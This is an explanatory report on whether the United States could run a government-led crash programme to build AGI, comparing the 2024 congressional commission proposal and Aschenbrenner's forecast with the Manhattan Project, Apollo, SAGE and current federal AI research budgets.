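# Could the United States Run a Manhattan Project for AGI?

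## What would a Manhattan Project for AGI be?

A Manhattan Project for AGI is a proposed crash programme in which the United States government would start and direct the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The name comes from the programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. A congressional commission proposed the idea to Congress in November 2024. Officials, think tanks and commentators have used the phrase for several quite different projects, and whether the United States could carry one out depends a good deal on which one they mean.

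Companies pursue AGI by training large models. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training adjusts the weights using many thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute has generally produced more capable models. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the leading ones today, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek follow some months behind and no federal laboratory is among the leaders.

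### The commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a twelve-member advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to report every year on how trade with China affects national security. The first of the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is to establish "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

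The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for US defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others.

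That is nearly the whole proposal. It has no budget, lead agency, site or deadline. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong's Reuters report on the release, noted that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. The goal is also unclear, because the commission's definition of AGI combines two standards, and a manager with a deadline would need to know which to aim for. The usual standard is systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", while systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task" are closer to what most researchers call superintelligence.

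The most official version of the proposal is essentially a very large procurement programme. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who brought the idea to the others, told Axios early in the second Trump administration that "It has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the rest to the executive branch. He saw this as consistent with the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which also ran on contracts with industry.

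The commission justified its proposal as a precaution. At a hearing on the report, Kuiken argued that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). Kuiken had also urged fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. On the day the report was published, a freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". An argument from possible surprise is appealing because it can be made with little evidence, but that also makes it weak. It may be enough to justify watching China closely, but Congress would probably want firmer evidence before paying for a crash programme.

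The commission has not publicly pressed for an AGI programme since. None of the ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) openly calls for one, although the one on advanced technology competition with China is classified. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI production. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), lists more ordinary AI proposals: security reviews of Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and a requirement that exporters certify that AI chip sales to China do not crowd out American needs.

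### Aschenbrenner's prediction

The best-known forecast of a government project came a few months before the commission's proposal. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He was predicting what would happen, whether or not anyone liked it.

Aschenbrenner predicts that models will keep improving in large jumps and that something will frighten Washington around 2026 or 2027. It could be a demonstration that AI can help novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading laboratories. In his forecast, Congress then appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, the laboratories merge, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location. He bases the speed of these events on the spring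 of 2020, when the country went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

Most of the supporting argument concerns control. Aschenbrenner thinks that a startup cannot protect its weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be a decisive weapon. These are reasons for a government to want control of AGI, but they don't show that it could build AGI as well as the companies could. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this, calling the project's competence "perhaps the most important free variable". The Covid analogy has the same gap. It is good evidence that Congress can spend enormous sums quickly, but much weaker evidence about what happens when Congress tries to buy a research organisation.

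As of December 2026, it is too early to judge Aschenbrenner's forecast, which has the project under way at some point between late 2026 and the end of 2028. The government has taken up the subject roughly on his schedule. In October 2026, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. But Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force that will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The government has announced no merger of AI laboratories and no national AGI cluster, and at the end of October Ackerman (2026) was still arguing for a takeover in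 *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

### When a crash programme could work at all

More money does not always make research faster. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell that AGI was one Manhattan Project away. Their answer depends on a problem's "surface area", meaning how far researchers can divide it into parts and work on them simultaneously. They suggest that if the United States had put 40% of its GDP into military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists could see how a bomb might be built, and different teams could work on enrichment, metallurgy and explosives.

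Once a field reaches that stage, Levin and Maas say it is on the "runway", and a government can sprint. By a sprint they mean, loosely, compressing a path of more than a decade into something between three and a half years (the Manhattan Project) and eight (Apollo). They propose six signs that the runway has come into view:

- Researchers can name a set of sub-problems that would add up to AGI if they solved each one separately.
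- They know roughly how performance rises with compute, data and training time.
- Progress depends more on capital, such as chips, than on rare scientific insight.
- Several approaches to each likely bottleneck are available in parallel.
- Experiments give results quickly.
- Laboratories, investors and governments behave as if they know how to use far more money.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field had most likely not reached that point, relying on the last of these signs. No AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time, had cost an estimated $12 million in compute. They reasoned that Silicon Valley would be investing far more heavily if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was within sprinting distance.

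Levin and Maas calculated that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of GDP at their peak, or about $80 billion a year for an economy the size of America's in 2020. They assumed that an effort on this scale would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". That is no longer true, as several technology companies now each spend more than $80 billion a year on long-lived assets, chiefly data centres and chips. The comparison is loose, because the same data centres also serve customers and not all of the money goes into training frontier models. Even so, by the paper's reasoning, the companies are acting as if they believe they are on the runway.

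They could be wrong. Levin and Maas recall that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like AGI, but the field turned out not to be at a stage where funding could get it there. Heavy spending shows what investors believe, and nobody has yet been able to list what AGI requires as physicists could for the bomb. Levin and Maas also take seriously the possibility that the last step will be a single theoretical breakthrough that extra money does little to speed up.

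If the companies are right, though, the state is in a very different position from the one Levin and Maas imagined. They pictured a government bringing ten to a hundred times the resources of any existing project. Ten times what one of the big companies now spends would be more than $800 billion a year.

### What has changed since 1942

The Manhattan Project ran on contracts, as Kuiken notes, but in 1942 no company was building an atomic bomb to sell. The government had to start the work, and the firms it hired would not otherwise have done it. Today, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) puts it, the development of powerful AI takes place "in the private sector, with very little government oversight". The companies have the researchers, the chips and the working models, and they are trying to build AGI on their own initiative.

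This makes a national project easier in one way, because Washington could buy much of what General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had to build from nothing. But a project now has to add something to an effort already under way, and that effort already uses many of the chips and researchers the project would want. Moving them from a company to the government does not by itself bring AGI closer, and the disruption could easily delay it.

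### Four things people mean

How much of this applies depends on the arrangement. The most literal one is a state-run laboratory, where the government owns the computers and manages the researchers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes a single project under direct government control as the extreme end of a spectrum of possible interventions. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, proposes something partly like this. Its plan is for a world-class AGI cluster on a military installation, with a general in charge, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine programme. The think tank wanted several such "moonshots" in parallel and believed the country could afford them because AGI is "not a pure hardware game". That is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's figure of trillions of dollars.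 Part of the explanation may be that the memo's aim is "acquiring" AGI platforms and applications, which could include buying them.

Aschenbrenner had in mind a merger that companies would be forced into, or would at least find hard to refuse; he put the word "voluntarily" in quotation marks. This would not require state ownership, since the laboratories and cloud providers might form a joint venture with the government and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. If the government monopolised the necessary computing power, it could in effect ban frontier training everywhere else, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says would have results similar to nationalisation. Some step of this kind may be unavoidable if the project is to be the only one. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a successful national project would probably have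 to prevent unauthorised AI development, for instance by absorbing friendly projects, and how to do this legally and institutionally remains an open research question.

The commission's version, in which the government gives companies large contracts, would disrupt much less. The companies would keep their staff, laboratories and model weights, and the government would become a very large customer whose orders take priority.

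Officials also use the name for programmes that apply AI to science, which causes much confusion. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites his remark as one sign of how far nuclear comparisons have spread in government. Wright's department now runs the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. Such a programme can succeed with models that somebody else has trained. It would not count as a national AGI project, which is one that the federal government starts and directs to build AGI, whoever owns the laboratories.

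Any of the three arrangements that aim at AGI could also include allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a US-led partnership of democracies, which would have more legitimacy but weaker security than a purely national project. The paper concedes that such a partnership may not be feasible.

### Three tests of feasibility

Whether the United States could run a Manhattan Project for AGI can be split into three questions, and the answer might be yes to one and no to the next. The first is whether the government could start and fund a project under its existing laws, budgets and politics. The second is whether the project could match the leading companies, producing models about as good as theirs at about the same time. The third is whether it could outpace them. The rest of the text applies these questions to each thing a project would need,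 including money, chips, people, legal authority and security.

For a state-run laboratory, outpacing means beating the companies. In a merger or a contracting programme, the companies are the project, so their progress should be compared with what they would have achieved if Washington had left them alone. A contracting programme therefore matches the frontier almost by definition, but it might still spend large sums on progress that was coming anyway. Outpacing is the last and hardest test, and the commission's proposal has to pass it because the commission asked for a race. Someone who mainly wants AGI under government control, as Aschenbrenner does, could settle for a project that only keeps up, provided that the government can stop anyone else from going faster.

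## How did the government mobilise science in the Second World War and the Cold War?

Before 1940 the federal government paid for hardly any research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. During the war it learned to pay universities and companies to do urgent research under contract. It later used much the same method for the Moon landings and the first continental air defence system. A Manhattan Project for AGI would use some version of this method.

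### Science under contract

In June 1940, as France was falling, the engineer and science administrator Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt approved it in less than ten minutes, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official Department of Energy history. The committee began with eight members and no other staff. A year later Roosevelt expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which had money from Congress and also covered medicine and engineering development.

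At its first meeting the committee decided to contract research out instead of doing it directly, which was a radical step at the time. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how officials surveyed universities' staff and equipment, then gave each problem to whoever could start with the fewest new people and buildings. They put speed ahead of cost or a fair spread of the money. MIT received 23% of the spending and Caltech almost 17%. OSRD never had more than about 1,500 people, but it spent $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 dollars) through more than 2,500 contracts. By October 1941 its research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists.

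OSRD's contracts were unusually loose. Each named a problem and a due date for the final report, and left the method to the researchers. OSRD could review a project within a week, and contractors usually started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing the contract. Most contracts were short, perhaps six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well.

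Patents caused more trouble, because the first contracts gave the government sole power to decide who would own any invention. Several companies refused to sign. They had spent years and a good deal of their own money building expertise, and under these terms a company might lose the right to use its own employees' inventions while its competitors got licences. After long negotiations, the government gave most companies first claim to the patents and kept a free licence for military use. It kept the stricter terms where it had supplied much of the equipment, and switched the atomic contracts to them once a bomb looked possible.

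If companies bargained this hard over side projects in 1940 and 1941, AI companies would presumably bargain much harder over their main product.

OSRD ran its programmes in very different ways. For radar, it concentrated the work in one new laboratory at MIT, which grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people. For penicillin, it relied on drug companies that paid for their own production work, which makes this the wartime programme most like AI today. Officials persuaded reluctant firms to take part, passed information between them, negotiated antitrust waivers and helped them get scarce equipment. Other agencies later helped build large plants. Monthly penicillin output rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945.

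OSRD was also funding research on synthetic penicillin, and the chance that it would succeed reportedly made firms slower to invest in plants for natural penicillin. The government can back several methods at once more easily when it, rather than firms, bears all the losses.

Much of the evidence about OSRD comes from the people who ran it, and Gross and Sampat warn that these people had policy agendas. OSRD's output is easier to verify, and Gross and Sampat count nearly 8,000 inventions and about 3,000 patents.

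### The scientific case for the bomb

The Manhattan Project grew out of OSRD. In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons. Splitting an atom releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany was probably working on them. Roosevelt appointed a committee in October 1939, but its first grant, the following February, was only $6,000.

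Physicists still had good reasons to doubt that anyone could build a bomb. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the type that splits readily when slow neutrons hit it. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1% heavier, so separating the two would be extremely hard. A bomb also needs a reaction driven by fast neutrons, and nobody had enough pure uranium-235 to test whether that would work. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, who led the chain-reaction experiments, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

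Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the programme in the spring of 1941 and again that summer. Neither review concluded that a weapon would be ready in time to affect the war. The first correctly predicted that a bomb could not be built before 1945.

A British report changed the outlook in July 1941 by estimating that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that one could be ready in about two years. In November, a third American review put the necessary amount at between two and 100 kilograms and the cost of separating it at $50 million to $100 million. These estimates were very rough, but they gave Bush a target amount and a list of ways to produce it. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. By the spring of 1942, as Gosling puts it, the programme had a clear goal and plenty of money, "but too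 little time".

### Five routes to bomb material

OSRD had five methods in view. Three would separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium:

- **Centrifuges** spin uranium gas so that the lighter atoms collect near the centre.
- **Gaseous diffusion** pushes the gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules pass slightly more easily.
- **Electromagnetic separation** sends charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.

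The other two would use a reactor, then called a pile, to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, another possible bomb material. One would use graphite to slow the neutrons and the other would use heavy water.

All of these methods were far too slow at laboratory scale. A single electromagnetic separator of the kind available in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235. Fermi's team produced the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, but their reactor would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

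In May 1942 the methods were still "five horses running neck and neck", in the words of an early OSRD history that Gross and Sampat quote. The scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five before anyone had proved that any would work. By the spring of 1943 they had dropped centrifuges, which many scientists had at first thought the best hope and which had received much of the early money for separation. They dropped heavy water soon after. If the government had backed only the favourite, it might well have had no bomb in 1945.

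### The Army takes over

Bush and James Conant, his deputy in the bomb work, wanted the Army to build the plants, since OSRD had no experience of construction on that scale. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942 and put Leslie Groves in charge in September. Groves insisted on moving from laboratory research to production in record time, even if that meant cutting short the usual scientific caution, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). OSRD handed over its contracts in May 1943. By then it had spent $19 million on fission, less than 1% of the whole project's eventual cost. Most of the rest paid for building and running factories.

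Groves had unusual freedom for an Army officer. A small committee led by Bush supervised the project, and Groves could settle most matters without going through the ordinary military bureaucracy. Materials were hard to get at first because every war programme needed the same steel, copper and machinery. Within days of taking over, Groves demanded the right to use the AAA rating, the highest wartime priority, which the War Production Board reserved for emergencies. The board's chairman refused, then gave in when Groves threatened to take the matter to the President. AAA was too drastic for routine purchases, and Groves did not get a suitably high rating for those until July 1943. The DX rating that the congressional commission wants for AI is today's counterpart to AAA.

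The project had three main sites. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, contractors built plants to enrich uranium. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Kodak, ran the electromagnetic plant, and Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant. At Hanford in Washington state, the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors. DuPont charged only its costs plus a fee of one dollar, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, and it wanted to leave the business once peace came. The University of California held the contract for the third site, Los Alamos in New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory designed the bomb. Bringing the designers together made sense because their work was hard to divide among institutions.

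In June 1944 about 129,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project. Roughly two-thirds were construction workers, and scientists were a small minority. Groves mostly added industrial capacity to the existing research.

The team tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, less than three years after Groves's appointment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the total cost at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. That was about fifteen times an early estimate of $148 million. In its most expensive year, the project took about 0.4% of GDP but only 1% of federal spending, because the government was spending so much on the rest of the war.

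Few people in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. The War Department discouraged members from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the department what amounted to a blank cheque while remaining, by Groves's account, "completely in the dark". Despite the secrecy, the Soviet Union had spies inside Los Alamos.

The race with Germany that had justified the Manhattan Project was largely imaginary. German scientists made little progress towards a bomb during the war, but the Allies only learned this in 1944. The mistake did not hinder the project. Fear of a rival can start a crash programme whether or not the rival is close, and this could also be true of an AGI project that officials justify by citing China.

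### Apollo

Apollo is a useful comparison because the United States was not fighting for its survival at the time. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, and Congress created NASA the following year. In 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human in space, President Kennedy set the goal of landing people on the Moon by the end of the decade, and Congress agreed to fund it. NASA achieved the first landing in July 1969.

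As in the war, most of the work went to contractors. About 400,000 people worked on the programme at its peak, and only a small fraction were on NASA's payroll. The Congressional Research Service puts the total cost at $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars, about a third of which went on the Saturn V rocket. Totals vary with what people include. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, counts the whole lunar effort, including the earlier Gemini flights, and gets $28.0 billion, or $326 billion in 2024 dollars.

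Apollo's share of the economy causes similar confusion. The usual figure of 0.4% of GDP counts Apollo alone. The Congressional Research Service bases it on spending of $3.0 billion in fiscal year 1966, which was 2.2% of the federal budget. CBS News' *Apollo 11* cites Dreier's estimate that NASA accounted for about 4.4% of the budget in 1966. That would be about 0.8% of GDP, but it covers the whole agency, including science missions and aeronautics.

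The two sources still don't quite agree. If $3.0 billion was 2.2% of the budget, then 4.4% was about $6 billion, but the Congressional Research Service gives NASA's total as $4.5 billion. The lower number may leave out some of the agency's accounts, such as construction and salaries. Either way, the appropriate figure for comparing an AGI project with Apollo is 0.4%, and for comparing it with all of NASA it is between 0.6% and 0.8%.

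Public funding on this scale did not last. Apollo spending peaked three years before the Moon landing, and NASA's budget proposal in 1973 stated that the programme had met its objectives and needed no more funding, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Such a rapid fall would be a bigger problem for an AGI project than for a programme that ends with a landing, because the AGI project would have to keep up with rivals after its first success.

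### SAGE

The government has also run a crash programme in computing. In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history of the programme. The Air Force now needed to track Soviet bombers across a continent, faster than people could with telephones and paper maps. Its solution was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, a network of computers that combined radar data into one picture and helped direct interceptors.

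Much of the necessary technology did not exist. Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT set up for this work, managed the system's integration, and companies built the parts. IBM made the computers, and Burroughs handled communication between sites. Each command centre used more than 49,000 vacuum tubes and weighed 250 tons, according to the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998). The software ran to about a million instructions, a size nobody had attempted before. At the peak, IBM alone had 7,000 employees on the project, according to the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?*.

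Estimates of the cost range from $8 billion in 1964 dollars to more than $10 billion. The lower figure averages $800 million a year over a decade, or very roughly 0.15% of GDP at the time. Spending in the peak year must have been somewhat higher.

SAGE worked as a computing project, but it arrived late for its purpose. By the time contractors finished the last of the 22 command centres in 1963, the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles. *A SAGE Defense*, from the Computer History Museum, points out that this made the system's value questionable, though some sites stayed in service until 1982. The government had fixed the specification before the threat changed, and this is a serious risk in a field that changes as fast as AI.

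| Programme | Main years | Cost at the time | Peak share of GDP | Peak workforce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD | 1940–1946 | $536 million | Roughly 0.1% (estimate) | 1,500 in the agency; tens of thousands of scientists under contract | Radar, proximity fuzes, mass-produced penicillin, early bomb research |
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $2.2 billion | 0.4% | About 129,000 | Atomic bombs in 1945 |
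| Apollo | 1960–1973 | $19.4 billion | 0.4% for Apollo alone; 0.6–0.8% for all of NASA | About 400,000 | Moon landing in 1969 |
| SAGE | 1950s–1963 | $8 billion to over $10 billion | About 0.15% on average (estimate) | 7,000 at IBM alone | Working air defence network, partly obsolete on completion |

### Lasting effects on the economy

Supporters of big research programmes often argue that these programmes pay for themselves by creating new industries. Two careful studies have tested this claim and reached different results.

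In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions that OSRD funded to study what happened afterwards in the places where the work was done. They found that the wartime contracts helped create technology clusters across the country, with more high-tech businesses and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. They attribute this to research and industry attracting more research and industry, which made the effects of temporary funding permanent.

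Just ten states received about 94% of OSRD's spending on weapons contracts and about 89% of its spending on medical ones. OSRD also chose institutions because they were already strong, and strong places might have grown anyway. This is the main difficulty for any study of whether research funding makes places grow, although the size of the wartime increase in funding makes it a better test than most.

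Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, studied American manufacturing from 1947 to 1992. They faced a similar problem, since NASA might have hired firms in places that were already doing well. They used declassified CIA documents about Soviet space technology to identify which industries in which counties had specialised in space-relevant technology before the race began. When the government spent more on space research because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, those places received a windfall for reasons that had little to do with their economic prospects.

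Work by NASA contractors increased output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing. But the wider economic effects were modest, and a summary from Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, reports limited evidence of nationwide growth. Kantor does not dispute the geopolitical benefits.

One plausible reason for the difference is that OSRD started from almost nothing. In 1940 there were few federal research contracts and few places where industry and university science had grown together. By the 1960s much of this was in place. An AGI project would be closer to Apollo in this respect, because it would begin with a far larger research system and an AI industry that is already rich. The federal share of national research has also fallen a long way since 1964. The project's supporters should probably defend it for what it is meant to build and leave out the spin-offs.

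### Which of the old conditions hold for AGI?

Money alone did not make these efforts work. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Washington also spent heavily on new energy technology, averaging about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars between 1975 and 1980. That matched Apollo's annual average and exceeded the Manhattan Project's $4 billion, but most observers think the results were much less impressive. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one goal and one customer, the government. The Congressional Research Service points out that the energy programme had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and that its technology had to sell in a private market.

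People keep using the Manhattan Project's name for other programmes. In 2009 the House of Representatives voted down a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" that had seven separate technical aims, from cheaper biofuel to nuclear fusion.

Five conditions seem to have mattered most: a known physical principle, a fixed end product, a single customer, the kind of public consent that war brings, and no private competitor. This is a rough list drawn from a handful of famous cases, and not every success had all five.

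The first condition partly holds for AGI. By late 1941 physicists could estimate, within a very wide range, how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. AI researchers know roughly how performance rises with training compute, but not how much compute would produce AGI. But unlike the physicists of 1942, who had no small bomb to experiment with, they can test today's models and see where they fail.

AGI does badly on the second condition. No single event would show that it had been built, whereas everyone at Los Alamos would know whether the bomb had gone off. The commission itself defined AGI in two ways. The government could write a particular test into its contracts, but companies would then train their models to pass that test. A narrower goal, such as automating a specific kind of military or scientific work, would be much easier to manage, but the project would no longer be aimed at AGI.

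A state-run laboratory could build AGI with the government as its only customer, but companies under contract would have to balance the government's wishes against those of their other customers.

Political consent for an AGI project is missing at the moment, but that could change quickly. During the Manhattan Project, the country was at war and had conscripted more than ten million people, and Congress funded the project without asking what the money was for. It is hard to imagine a modern Congress doing the same for a project whose cost might grow fifteenfold. Apollo is a more encouraging precedent, because a frightening Soviet success was enough to win it years of open funding in peacetime. The government's Covid vaccine programme drew explicitly on the Manhattan Project and succeeded, but Gross and Sampat think that a fractured political environment may have made the wider research response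 harder than in the 1940s.

The last condition, the absence of a private competitor, does not hold at all for AGI, and it bears most directly on whether a project could match or outpace the companies. OSRD could recruit most of the country's leading physicists because nobody else was offering them very high pay to build the same thing. An AGI project would have to compete with its most important suppliers or work through them.

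Working through companies has a better record than the Manhattan Project comparison might suggest. With penicillin, and again with the Covid vaccines, the government achieved a great deal by coordinating the work of companies that had the necessary skills, supporting testing and helping them expand production. But the penicillin firms were reluctant to invest until officials pushed them, and AI companies need no such push. Government help would matter to AI companies mainly where they run short of something that money alone cannot quickly buy.

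## How much federal research money goes to AI?

In fiscal year 2025, federal agencies put an estimated $2.4 billion into research whose main purpose was AI, roughly 1.2% of what they committed to all research. Matching a peak year of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, at 0.4% of GDP, would now cost about $120 billion, or some fifty times as much.

The current budget shows which agencies have experience funding AI research, what they fund, and how far spending would have to rise for an AGI project. Roosevelt's uranium committee started with a grant of $6,000, so a small budget today doesn't mean the government couldn't afford such a project.

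### From two-thirds of national research to less than a fifth

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) tracks research spending for the federal government. According to its report *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), federal funding for research and development peaked as a share of GDP in 1964, at 1.86%, when it covered 67% of American R&D spending. By 2022 it had fallen to 0.63% of GDP and covered 18% of R&D spending, while the share funded by business had risen from 31% to 75%.

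Federal research funding rose from 0.71% of GDP in 1953 to 1.31% in 1957, the year of Sputnik, and kept climbing until 1964. It then fell to just over 1% by the late 1970s, recovered somewhat in the 1980s, and has mostly stayed between 0.6% and 0.9% since the mid-1990s. Business has spent more on research than the government every year since 1980.

The government now funds almost twice as much research as it did in 1964, after inflation, so "decline" is slightly misleading. But the economy grew faster, and business research grew much faster than either. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* estimates that Americans carried out $993 billion of research in 2024, with business funding about three-quarters and the federal government about 19%.

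The government also relies less on companies to do the research it funds. In 1964 companies carried out 57% of federally funded research, much of it for defence and space. In 2024 the estimated shares were 19% for companies, 43% for federal laboratories and research centres, and 31% for universities. These figures come mainly from surveys of the organisations that do the research. NCSES's *Summary of federal obligations and outlays*, which uses agencies' own records, puts the companies' share at about 39% in fiscal 2024. The two methods aren't directly comparable, but even 39% is well below 57%. A contracting programme like the one the congressional commission proposed would therefore return to a way of funding research that the government uses less now than it did during Apollo.

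### The federal AI tables

The best public count of federal AI research comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across agencies and reports to Congress every year. Its latest report, the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), came out in May 2026, a year after the budget request it accompanies.

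NITRD sorts federal computing research into twelve categories, one of which is AI. Money in that category is core AI research funding. NITRD's examples include general work on machine learning and machine vision, algorithms for processing language, and chips designed for neural networks. Agencies also report the AI portion of programmes they file in the other categories, such as robotics or data management.

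| Millions of dollars | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 550 | 549 | 412 |
| Defense Department, excluding DARPA | 359 | 430 | 340 |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 |
| Energy Department | 352 | 481 | 396 |
| National Institutes of Health | 290 | 289 | 172 |
| Department of Agriculture | 102 | 102 | 92 |
| All other agencies | 261 | 182 | 180 |
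| **Core AI research** | **2,237** | **2,357** | **1,834** |
| AI work in other categories | 1,674 | 1,834 | 989 |
| **Total** | **3,911** | **4,191** | **2,823** |

The money is spread across many agencies. The National Science Foundation, which mainly funds university research, has the largest civilian budget for AI research. The Defense Department, including DARPA, accounts for about a third of federal spending on core AI research. The Department of Agriculture spends nearly a third as much on it as DARPA does.

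DARPA, the agency people most often associate with ambitious computing research, put $731 million into electronics in 2025, more than twice what it put into core AI. Its 2026 request would raise electronics to $1 billion and cut core AI by a quarter. Some of the electronics work probably helps AI by improving chips, but the table of AI work filed in other categories has no entry for DARPA. The published figures may therefore understate how much of DARPA's research is relevant to AI.

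None of this money pays for an attempt at AGI. NITRD describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". Its priorities include the basic methods of learning and reasoning, the security of AI systems, shared datasets, and ways to measure performance, but not training a frontier model. The fiscal 2025 request for the National AI Research Institutes, among the best-known federal AI programmes, was only $72 million across several agencies.

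There is a reasonable economic argument for this division of labour. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in its *Innovation Lightbulb* that companies underinvest in early research because much of the benefit goes to other people, so public money does the most good there. If that's right, a modest federal AI budget can be well spent and still be poor preparation for running a frontier laboratory, because an agency that reviews university proposals learns to judge ideas but gets little practice at assembling a huge computing cluster and deciding which training run to put on it.

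### How solid is the larger total?

Adding the AI work in other categories raises the 2025 figure from $2.4 billion to $4.2 billion. The extra $1.8 billion is much less certain than the core figure, because agencies have to estimate how much of a broader programme is about AI.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplies more than half of the federal research money that goes to AI. In 2024, 2025 and the 2026 request, it counts as AI 40.3% of its data-management research, 37.7% of its research on how people interact with computers, and 24.3% of its computing infrastructure. The data-management percentage stays the same even though the 2026 request would cut that budget by almost 40%. The matching percentages suggest that NIH applies a fixed formula rather than counting project by project.

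Biomedical data management is very different from building AGI, so the core figure is a better measure of the government's relevant experience. Even that figure includes a good deal of applied research in farming and medicine.

The upper limit is an estimated $11.6 billion, the 2025 total for all twelve categories of reported federal computing research, including supercomputers, networks and cybersecurity. Redirecting all of it to AGI would still have provided only about a tenth of a peak Manhattan Project year.

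### Is the government cutting AI research?

The 2026 request looks like a severe cut. It would reduce funding for core AI research by 22% from the 2025 estimate, and the wider total by a third. Core AI funding would fall by a quarter at the National Science Foundation and by about 40% at NIH.

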